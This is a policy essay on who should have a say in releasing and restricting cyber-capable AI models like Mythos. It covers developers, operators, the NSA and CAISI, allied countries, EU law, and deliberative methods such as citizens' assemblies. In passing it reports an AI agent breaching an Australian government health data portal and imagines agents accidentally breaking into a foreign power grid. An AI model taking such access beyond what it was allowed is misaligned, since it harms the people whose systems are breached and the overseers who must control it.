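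That gap doesn't prove that the public needs a seat. Someone could accept every rating in the study and conclude instead that AI needs a stronger regulator. Airline passengers are also vulnerable to engineering mistakes, but they don't vote on aircraft design. Saeri and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries address the gap with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, which barely exist for AI. The case for giving the public a direct say is strongest while those protections are missing.

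One panellist argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risk, so making them responsible would hold the wrong people accountable. That seems right about who should have to prevent attacks, but a patient can still help decide how much risk is acceptable.

The study has other limits. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, people worried about AI may have been more likely to volunteer, and the last round ended five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The survey asked about responsibility as a whole, so the results don't distinguish who could act from who should. The researchers think the remaining disagreement about responsibility mostly reflects differences in values, so more data won't settle it.

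### The people who build and repair software

AI developers usually know about a danger first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Nobody outside the companies could have warned officials that early. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether they all did.

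Developers stand to lose sales, reputation and, since June, permission to serve foreign customers. They have a conflict of interest because a company that delays a release alone bears the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the extra safety. They want to make the final decision on release, with government testing under predictable rules. They will always have one kind of veto, since a company can decline to release its model.

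Software vendors know their own products and are often the only ones who can patch them. They can lose customers if attackers exploit a flaw, so they want early access to models and enough time to fix what they find. They also benefit from getting a model before their competitors do, and from keeping embarrassing flaws quiet. Some vendors hold several roles. Google builds frontier models, sells software and runs a large cloud business, so a body that gave one seat to each role could have three people from Google.

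Open-source maintainers have the clearest claim based on responsibility. They know the code and repair it, often unpaid and in their own time. Some work for companies that sell products built on the same code, but most have little to gain from a particular release date. Several have asked for a slower flow of reports. They deserve a vote on the pace, though probably not an unlimited veto, because users remain exposed to the flaws while reports are delayed.

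Independent security researchers know how attackers work and can check claims that companies and agencies make about their own models, unless a restriction cuts off their access. Many want verified access and a chance to challenge the government's evidence, though those who sell security products also have a commercial reason to want the best tools.

Researchers' knowledge has limits too. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026), a post about water, power and emergency care, argues that the threats come from cyber but most of the fixes come from engineering. People who find bugs for a living rarely know how to turn a finding into something a plant engineer can use, so a researcher is a poor substitute for someone who runs a water system.

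### Large and small operators

Large operators of critical infrastructure know how their networks depend on one another, and a failure can cut off millions of customers. At a panel in June, Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone who gets access, because their choices affect the public. He wanted a "public and transparent and well-coordinated process", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Comcast might well gain access through such a process, so it has an interest in arguing for one. But Garg's worry that a private list will leave out someone important applies even more to companies much smaller than Comcast.

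Not all operators want wider access. Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health organisations, fears that a careless roll-out could put the sector at risk. It points to Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating break-ins that attackers began abusing in 2012. According to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* (2026), efforts to curb the abuse made little progress until 2023. A hospital can reasonably want access to Mythos for its own suppliers and still want few organisations to have it.

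#### The case for small providers

Small operators are poorly equipped to use a model even if they get one. A small American water utility typically has one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). The country has about 100,000 water districts. But people at these utilities know how long a pump can stay offline and whether anyone is available to install an update on a Friday night, and few people at an AI company do.

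Cleaveland (2026) argues in *Project Kaleidoscope* that free tools and credits won't help such organisations much without people to work beside them. She cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a cyber resilience programme as those working alone. This suggests that a small utility, if consulted, might ask for a person's help, though finishing a programme isn't the same as stopping an attack. Without consulting the utility, a developer might offer free use of its model when the utility needs a person for two days a month.

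State and local governments have a similar problem. *States brace for AI-driven cyber attacks* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that only 22% of state security chiefs in one survey felt confident of protecting the public's data, down from 48% in 2022. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited states and other agencies to join a defence group, with $100,000 in credits on offer, but capped it at 100 members. That is far fewer than the number of cities, counties and school districts.

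In August the White House and Texas launched a project that gives water utilities free assessments, repairs and defensive tools. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar programme for hospitals in South Carolina. These projects may well protect patients sooner than a place on a committee would, but they don't let a hospital influence when the next AI model is released. If hospitals do get a place, a technician who is already doing three jobs can't attend the meetings unless someone pays for a replacement.

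Small operators also have conflicts of interest. They would like someone else to pay for their security, and they may exaggerate how long a repair takes. Those are reasons to check their claims, as one would check a developer's.

### Who speaks for everyone else?

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the founders of Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability, responded in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026). They praised the company for warning others, but complained that its partners included no accountability organisation, civil society group or labour union. Anthropic had turned to large companies, many of which profit from the spread of AI.

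The complaint is much stronger as an objection to how Anthropic chose its priorities than as an objection to who did the repairs, where it is weak. Glasswing existed to fix software, and a union can't patch an operating system. Scorah and Petras acknowledge that Mythos can be seen as a cybersecurity problem that needed a cybersecurity response. But Anthropic also decided whose systems to protect first, and a nurses' union might have had useful things to say about that.

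Workers can contribute two kinds of knowledge. Employees of AI companies may see managers cut a test short, but they risk their jobs if they report it. Some also own shares in their employers, which gives them another reason to keep quiet. Even so, more than 1,000 of them publicly asked the US government in July to support international work on ways to pace AI development, CBS News reported. Scorah and Petras want secure channels between such employees and outsiders such as state attorneys general and journalists. Nurses and plant operators know what happens on a shift when the computers stop working. They need a union or professional body that can speak for them before a decision is made, since a whistleblowing line only helps afterwards.

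Civil society groups know about privacy, civil rights and the ways institutions avoid scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, has asked the White House to publish its testing framework. These groups mainly want to see the rules and be heard. But voters didn't choose them, and a group that depends on a few donors may follow those donors' priorities. Back Channel's founders advise funders to pool their money in joint projects, and Back Channel would benefit if funders did so.

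Members of the public have the most to lose in total, but usually little information and no organisation. They also have mixed interests. The same person may be a patient, a taxpayer and an investor in AI shares. Scorah and Petras cite a poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted human control put ahead of speed, which doesn't tell an official whether to give hospitals 90 days. Public members, perhaps selected by lot, would have to answer a more specific question about acceptable losses. (People abroad use the same software, so their governments have a claim as well.)

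Congress can speak for the public with legal authority, but it depends on the executive branch for most of its information, and its members also have donors and local employers to think about. The Congressional Research Service describes their choice as whether to keep testing voluntary or make it compulsory for some models. In August, lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Such complaints have little force unless Congress passes a law or withholds money.

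### Should the NSA or CAISI lead evaluation?

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing frontier models when Trump's June order let the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. Some officials felt that the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight. Companies including OpenAI defended CAISI.

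The argument for the NSA is based on its abilities. VandeHei says it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them and to handle an encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland compound, and it can use classified tools and knowledge of foreign hackers. Semafor's *View* adds that early knowledge of a model could help the government with attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this private.

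That last advantage is also the main objection. The NSA has the same conflict between attack and defence here as in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and it is also a customer. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants "access to all the models" and is trying to bring in better AI faster. The NSA might therefore prefer to keep a useful hacking model to itself, or might be lenient with a supplier. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

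The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose judgement they were checking.

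CAISI's supporters can point to its record and its openness. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, often of models with their safeguards reduced or removed. As a civilian body, it could publish its findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it also has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. That is hard to reconcile with VandeHei's claim that only the NSA can do the job. Perhaps both are partly right, since CAISI's staff are expert but few. CAISI also has its own conflict of interest, because it is industry's main point of contact in government and companies have lobbied to protect it.

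The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among agencies. CAISI would review models, and CISA would supply information about threats. The Commerce Department's export-control office could restrict a model only after CAISI made a written finding. In an emergency shutdown, the government would give Congress its evidence within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Companies may tell CAISI less if what they say can be used to shut them down, so the proposal avoids review thresholds that depend on what they volunteer.

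A civilian lead seems better in principle because it can be independent of the NSA's interest in spying. The NSA can still lend CAISI its testers, and the centre's agreements already allow people from several agencies to do classified testing.

CAISI is not currently ready to take over, though. In June, officials told it to stop publishing assessments. By November it had a new name, no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people hope this will bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear politicians will soften its findings. Neither the companies nor other agencies have to follow its advice. A civilian evaluator would lose much of its advantage over the NSA without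 a protected right to publish.

### Two ways to share out the powers

The table compares two designs. The security-led design bases seats on the Federal Register text of the June order and, where the order doesn't specify them, on what officials did in 2026. The civilian-led design starts from the Atlantic Council's division of work and the Federation's call for published partner criteria, but goes further than either organisation proposed by giving votes to small operators and members of the public.

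Each cell shows the power held under the security-led design, then under the civilian-led one. A dash means no stated power, and anyone who can decide alone has a veto. Both designs leave who discloses flaws and who pays for repairs largely unchanged, so the table omits those decisions.

| Participant | Release | First access | Safeguards | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | veto / veto | vote / vote | veto / veto | informed / heard |
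| Software vendors and maintainers | – / informed | – / heard | – / heard | – / heard |
| Large operators | – / informed | – / heard | – / heard | – / heard |
| Small operators | – / informed | – / vote | – / heard | – / vote |
| Researchers and outside evaluators | – / heard | – / heard | – / heard | informed / heard |
| Security agencies, led by the NSA | heard / heard | vote / heard | heard / heard | veto / heard |
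| CAISI and the Commerce Department | heard / veto | heard / vote | heard / heard | heard / vote |
| Congress | – / informed | – / informed | – / – | – / veto |
| Workers and civil society | – / informed | – / heard | – / heard | – / heard |
| Members of the public | – / informed | – / heard | – / informed | – / vote |

Agencies can do more than the security-led column shows. The order lets officials comment on a release, but VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei also compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. In June, the Commerce Department also used its separate export powers as a veto. The civilian-led design would make that veto formal and require reasons for it.

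Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned at the June panel that a future administration could turn even the voluntary scheme into an approval process. A formal veto would make that easier, which is a good reason to write the 30-day expiry into law.

Under the civilian-led design, small operators and public members vote on the rules for acceptable risk, which Congress approves, but not on individual models. This way, a hospital technician doesn't have to judge exploit tests at short notice.

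Giving affected people a veto favours whatever happens when nobody agrees, so it is less fair than it sounds. In the earlier example of the 90-day delay, immediate release cuts the large firms' expected loss from $300 million to $200 million and raises the small hospitals' from $20 million to $60 million. If both groups had a veto and the model stayed private until they agreed, the hospitals could prevent release by refusing to negotiate. The firms could secure immediate release in the same way if the model were released by default. Waiting isn't always safe, since attackers may soon have another model.

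More seats can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share a duty that nobody carries it out. A body with ten kinds of member would still need one named official to sign each decision and explain it.

### How organised groups crowd out the rest

As an invented example, suppose a change in the access rules would save one developer $50 million and cost each of 200,000 clinics $500. The clinics would lose $100 million in total, twice what the developer gains. But if a serious submission costs $20,000 to prepare, the developer will send one, and no single clinic will spend that much to avoid a $500 loss. Officials could then consider every submission fairly and still approve a change that costs more than it saves.

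The imbalance grows because people who attend early meetings help write the criteria for later ones and learn which official to call. Scorah and Petras describe their own field as fragmented and short of money. They say its total annual funding is less than one frontier lab spends in a day.

Selection rules can correct part of this. The Federation wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on each organisation's function. That would let a regional water utility show that it qualifies without knowing anyone at Anthropic. A decision-making body could also reserve places for small operators, allow each company only one seat however many roles it has, and limit how long members serve.

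Trade associations can represent members who are too busy to attend, but their largest members may dominate them. Health-ISAC published its warning about Mythos with Quest Diagnostics, a national laboratory company. The warning's advice may suit rural clinics too, but an official should ask how many of those clinics helped write it.

Reserved seats stay empty if people can't afford to fill them. A small utility needs money to cover its technician's shifts, and public members need an adviser who doesn't work for a developer. AI companies could reasonably pay for this through a levy that goes into a fund they don't control. Members might hesitate to vote against a developer that paid them directly or gave them free credits it could withdraw. Pooling money among civil society groups, as Scorah and Petras suggest, would give them more influence, though it could push groups that disagree into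 a single position.

Members should also have to disclose their employers, funders, shareholdings, government contracts and early access to models. The Delphi study is a modest example. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded it and reviewed its design, and the study found finance to be one of the most vulnerable sectors. The researchers disclosed the funding, stated that the bank had no influence on the results, and kept authors with competing interests out of the design and analysis, so readers can judge whether these precautions were enough.

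Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, so a member with a direct stake in a decision should sometimes take no part in it. A vendor shouldn't vote on whether its rival gets early access. The NSA could disclose that it buys a developer's models without revealing how it uses them, and leave the final judgement on those models to someone else. Outsiders can't currently check for such conflicts, because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose which models went through a review.

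## What say do other countries have?

Including more people in an American process would still leave out most of the people whose computers are at risk, because they live in other countries. A hospital in Leeds or Nairobi runs much the same operating systems and browsers as one in Ohio. When US officials decide who gets a cyber-capable model first, they also decide who abroad has to wait for it.

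### How the risk crosses borders

A cyberattack can do great damage in a country it wasn't aimed at. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an analysis from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, gives the example of a computer worm that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. The worm spread by accident to more than 200,000 systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it.

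Banks can suffer even if their own systems are secure, because they lend to one another. Economists at the International Monetary Fund think extreme cyber losses could leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a global body of financial regulators, said banks are so closely linked that "we can't just have a single sort of national approach" (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

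Few countries could respond by building their own model. The European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

### Who got Mythos, and when

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was more involved than most foreign authorities. It received Mythos Preview early and in April published an evaluation of how the model performed in simulated attacks. Anthropic says AISI also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

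British banks waited longer. On 16 April, Anthropic's regional head said they would have the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But at the end of May, Bailey said they had still not worked out access. Several large American banks already had the model, which gave them a head start on finding flaws in their own systems. Three big Japanese banks expected access at about that time, according to Sakamaki's *Japan, US tackle AI cyberthreats as megabanks prepare to access Mythos* (2026).

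The White House caused some of the delay. When euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos on 4 May, none of their governments had access, and American officials had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, according to The Next Web. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which summarises a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says officials blocked the plan because they were worried about security and feared that more users would leave the US government too little computing power to use Mythos itself. Allies could have helped with the second problem by offering data-centre capacity.

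The EU had to ask repeatedly for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to its own cyber model. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

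The two sides then had to settle the terms. Europe needed secure arrangements for using the model, and heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. A European agency that uses an American company's model to look for its own weak points may reveal them to that company. MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September that ENISA had access to the newer Mythos 5.

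#### The June cut-off

The US export controls of 12 June applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Americans lost access too, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have cut off only foreign nationals, so the next such order may well affect them alone.

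American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complains that there was "absolutely no European say at all" in the shutdown. Britain's position was hardly better. AISI had helped to test the disputed safeguards, but Anthropic's account of the directive mentions no exception for allied testers. Of the rights that a seat can carry, described earlier, Britain had a right to be informed about the model, at the company's discretion, but no recognised right to be heard by the government that shut it down.

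### What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers are countries with significant diplomatic or economic influence but no AI industry to match America's or China's. Chatham House says they could align with a superpower or coordinate with one another.

A country can align itself with the United States or China, offering American or Chinese companies public data, energy or favourable treatment in return for advanced models or help building data centres. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chatham House thinks alignment makes sense for some countries, but it warned nine days before the export controls that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The directive made no public exception for Britain, Japan or South Korea, although all three belong to Pax Silica, an American-led technology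 alliance.

Countries that coordinate can negotiate as a bloc. Chatham House argues that AI companies share some of these countries' interests, because the companies want customers to trust their products and don't want a cyber crisis to disrupt the systems everyone uses. The EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others already belong to a loose network that shares information about AI risks. The institute proposes strengthening the network to support cross-border emergency teams, and suggests Switzerland, Singapore or Britain as hosts for private talks during a crisis.

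This plan gives middle powers more influence over companies than over the White House, which can overrule the companies. Their best threat against Washington is to buy AI elsewhere. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that unilateral control might increase American leverage for now but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. But the threat would take years to carry out. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years, as part of a package estimated at €422 billion, and has yet to confirm the financing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

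Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should race to match American models. She would rather see smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. She asks whether closing the gap is worth the cost if the best model is only a few percentage points ahead. For much office work it probably isn't. Cybersecurity is a harder case, because a new model can be far better at writing exploits than the one before it, as Mythos Preview was.

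Technical skill may be the most useful thing a middle power can offer. AISI got early access because developers wanted its tests, and few governments have a comparable team. Britain is now offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which could give them an independent view of a model without hiring their own specialists. But even a country with good testers depends on developers being willing to give it access to their models.

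### What EU law adds

The EU has turned part of that goodwill into a legal duty. Its AI Act covers *general-purpose AI*, models that can do many kinds of task, and places extra obligations on developers whose models could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must assess at least four "systemic" risks, including cyber offence, according to a reference article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

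A signatory first works out how its model could contribute to attacks and how serious that risk is. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds precautions and repeats the assessment until every risk is acceptable. Staged access is one possible precaution, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

Before putting the model on the EU market, the developer sends a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the model later causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to report it. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code went far beyond what the industry was already doing and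 could meaningfully improve safety if developers widely adopted it.

European officials therefore have a right to be informed before release, but the developer doesn't need their approval. The developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable, and members of the public have no formal part in that decision. A patient in Lyon does have a regulator who should have read the report, which a patient in Ohio can't count on.

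The report may also come late when a company stages access to a model. The duty to report depends on the model reaching the EU market, but the company can first give it to American partners, who may spend months finding flaws in software that Europeans also use. Mythos Preview was in use for almost two months before Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access.

In spring 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would use its coming stronger enforcement powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. The powers took effect in August, and ENISA got access to Mythos 5 the next month. The Commission said Anthropic had granted the access after discussions, though the powers may have helped without being used. CEPS argues that the AI Office also needs its own staff to test offensive cyber abilities, because otherwise it has to rely on what developers tell it. Even with those powers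 and staff, a regulator can do little about an open-weight model once people have copied the file.

### What governments have agreed with one another

| Effort | Who takes part | What it commits states to |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Exchanging views on risks and setting up a channel for AI incidents |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Nothing; it supplies evidence |
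| UN Global Dialogue | All governments, along with companies, academics and civil society | Discussion, next in New York in May 2027 |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members | If agreed: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI from bad actors |

#### The United States and China

The two governments said in May that they would reopen talks on AI safety, which had been paused since 2024. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents at a summit in Washington in September. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, Washington would need a quick way to assure Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack.

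Details of how the channel would work are still missing. Before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

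Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the November talks to cover how each country tests models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The main result he announced was a different one, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

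None of this gives third countries a say. Australia, for example, would not be part of the hotline, even though one of the incidents that made it seem urgent was an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal.

#### The United Nations

Nearly every country takes part in the UN's talks on AI, but they have little to decide there. The UN's scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, warning that policymakers may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

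*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, examined the governments' statements and found very little in them about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Participants agreed more readily on wider access to the technology. Wider access could eventually help a poor country's hospitals defend themselves, but it wouldn't give that country's government a say in when the next hacking tool comes out.

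In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The respondents were self-selected, so the submissions don't measure world opinion, but they give some reason to doubt that giving a government a say always gives its people one.

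#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He also wants developers to tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

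According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Burnham could point to a recent hack of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools appear to have helped somebody carry out, and organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But leaders won't be asked to agree to the compact until late November 2027, and Anthropic forecasts that many other companies will have Mythos-class models well before then.

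The compact's openness rules would probably help other countries most, because governments can't object to risks they don't know about. As proposed, the compact doesn't require a developer or its government to consult affected countries before a release or a cut-off. It needs American support because the G20 works by consensus. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

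### National control or shared decisions?

One argument for leaving such decisions with American officials is that voters can vote them out. This argument is much weaker abroad, because a British patient can't vote in American elections or hold the British government accountable for a decision it had no part in.

The practical case for national control is better. The US government has legal power over the companies and can act in an evening, while nearly 170 states could not agree on a release date quickly enough to be useful. Bessent also argues that the American lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and a long international review could shrink that lead. Other governments also have mixed motives. Many of them spy, so an ally might want a model for the same reasons the NSA does.

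Then there are leaks. Some invented numbers show how much extra participants might matter. Suppose that each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model in a year, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing in June, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Ten more organisations, all foreign agencies, would raise the chance of a leak to about 65%. If each of those ten were ten times as likely to leak as the others, the figure would be about 78%. Careless newcomers are therefore a serious danger, while careful ones add little to the risk that the company has already accepted by admitting 200 others. This supports strict security conditions for everyone with access, as ENISA's long negotiations suggest, but not using nationality as a test. The known unauthorised access to Mythos went through one of Anthropic's own vendors.

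Allies could also have a say without access to the model. They could comment on the criteria for early access, receive a summary of test results and get a warning before a cut-off, none of which would expose the model to theft. A day's notice in June would have let British hospitals move their work to another model. It might also have given somebody time to exploit the jailbreak, if that was as dangerous as the US government feared. Officials could skip the warning in a real emergency and explain their decision to allies afterwards. They could easily have given that explanation during the weeks of talks with Anthropic that followed the cut-off.

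## What happens when the public deliberates on AI?

Governments and members of Congress can speak for the public, but they have little idea what people would think about AI cyber risk if given time to study it. Public deliberation is a way to find out, and researchers, companies and governments have tried it many times on AI. Participants mostly discussed chatbots, AI agents and automated decisions about things like jobs and housing. Nobody seems to have asked a deliberating group who should get access to a model that can hack.

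### From a lottery to a vote

A *citizens' assembly* begins with a lottery. The organiser typically sends invitations to thousands of randomly chosen homes, then holds a second draw among the people who accept, adjusted so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age, region and education. People with spare time and an interest in politics are still more likely to accept. Paying members reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

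Suppose an assembly is asked whether software makers should get a new model 90 days before everyone else, partly to protect small hospitals. Members would first read a briefing that sets out the case on each side. They would discuss it in small groups, with a facilitator to stop confident speakers from taking over, and agree on questions for experts. A security researcher, a hospital technician and someone from an AI company might then answer them in front of the whole assembly. After more discussion, the members would draft joint recommendations, argue about the wording and vote. Officials would get the recommendations and the reasons for them.

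Assemblies take days, so most are small. If hospital staff made up 2% of the population, a purely random draw of 40 people would include none of them about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). With 200 people, that falls to about 2%. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups get them.

A *deliberative poll* usually involves more people for less time. It measures what each person thinks before and after deliberating, and doesn't ask the group to reach a consensus. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on an online platform at Stanford University. Participants first take a survey in which they rate proposals from 0 to 10 or choose "no opinion". They then get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and join randomly assigned rooms of about 5 to 12 people. An automated moderator gives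 each speaker up to 45 seconds before calling the next person in the queue, and the group can vote to move on. Each room writes and ranks questions for a panel of experts. After the last panel, everyone takes the survey again.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a study in which participants rated discussions on this platform, despite the 45-second limit, about as highly as ones led by a person, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

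Recruitment matters as much as the discussion. Researchers drew addresses at random and recruited 526 registered voters for America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll on subjects such as immigration and health care, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026). A sample recruited this way supports claims about the whole country better than a panel of people who signed up to answer surveys online.

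Deliberation is meant to inform its participants, so even a perfect sample stops being typical of the public once its members have studied the subject. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's worry that people who took no part may disagree with the participants' new opinions and not feel represented by them. The usual reply is that the result shows what the public would think under good conditions. That seems a fair reason for officials to take the result seriously, but it doesn't mean the rest of the public has consented.

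### What a control group adds

People can change their answers between two surveys for reasons that have nothing to do with deliberation. They may have seen the news, or the first survey may have made them think. A control group takes both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. The organiser can then estimate

effect of deliberation = (change among participants) − (change among controls)

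Suppose support for the 90-day head start rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% among controls. Deliberation then accounts for 7 points of the participants' 12-point increase.

Goyal and colleagues examined two large forums that Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook, one in 2022 on the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality project, and one in 2023 on generative AI. Views in the control groups generally moved closer together without any discussion, while participants' views moved closer on some issues and further apart on others. Without a control group, an organiser could easily have credited discussion with agreement that a second survey would have produced anyway.

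Goyal and colleagues also measured how far people changed places relative to one another, using a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

If three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8, and each later goes up by one point, their order stays the same and τ is 1. If they finish at 6, 5 and 9 instead, one of the three pairs has swapped, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. In the Meta forums, τ was lower among participants than among controls on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Some sceptics therefore ended up more supportive than people who had started out as supporters, so deliberation did more than push everyone towards the middle.

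They might have done so for bad reasons. To check, the researchers had an AI model rate 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberation involving 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well. Whether an argument was new to the group made no comparable difference. The event had no control group, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of arguments between groups, so the link may not be causal. But the finding is a reason to give people time to explain their views before adding more facts to the briefing.

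### How organisers can tilt the result

An organiser can steer a deliberation towards a particular answer without tampering with the votes. They can ask a question that assumes the answer, leave a good argument out of the briefing or invite a weak expert to speak for one side. A control group can show that deliberation changed people's opinions, but it won't reveal any of these tactics, even if a slanted briefing caused most of the change.

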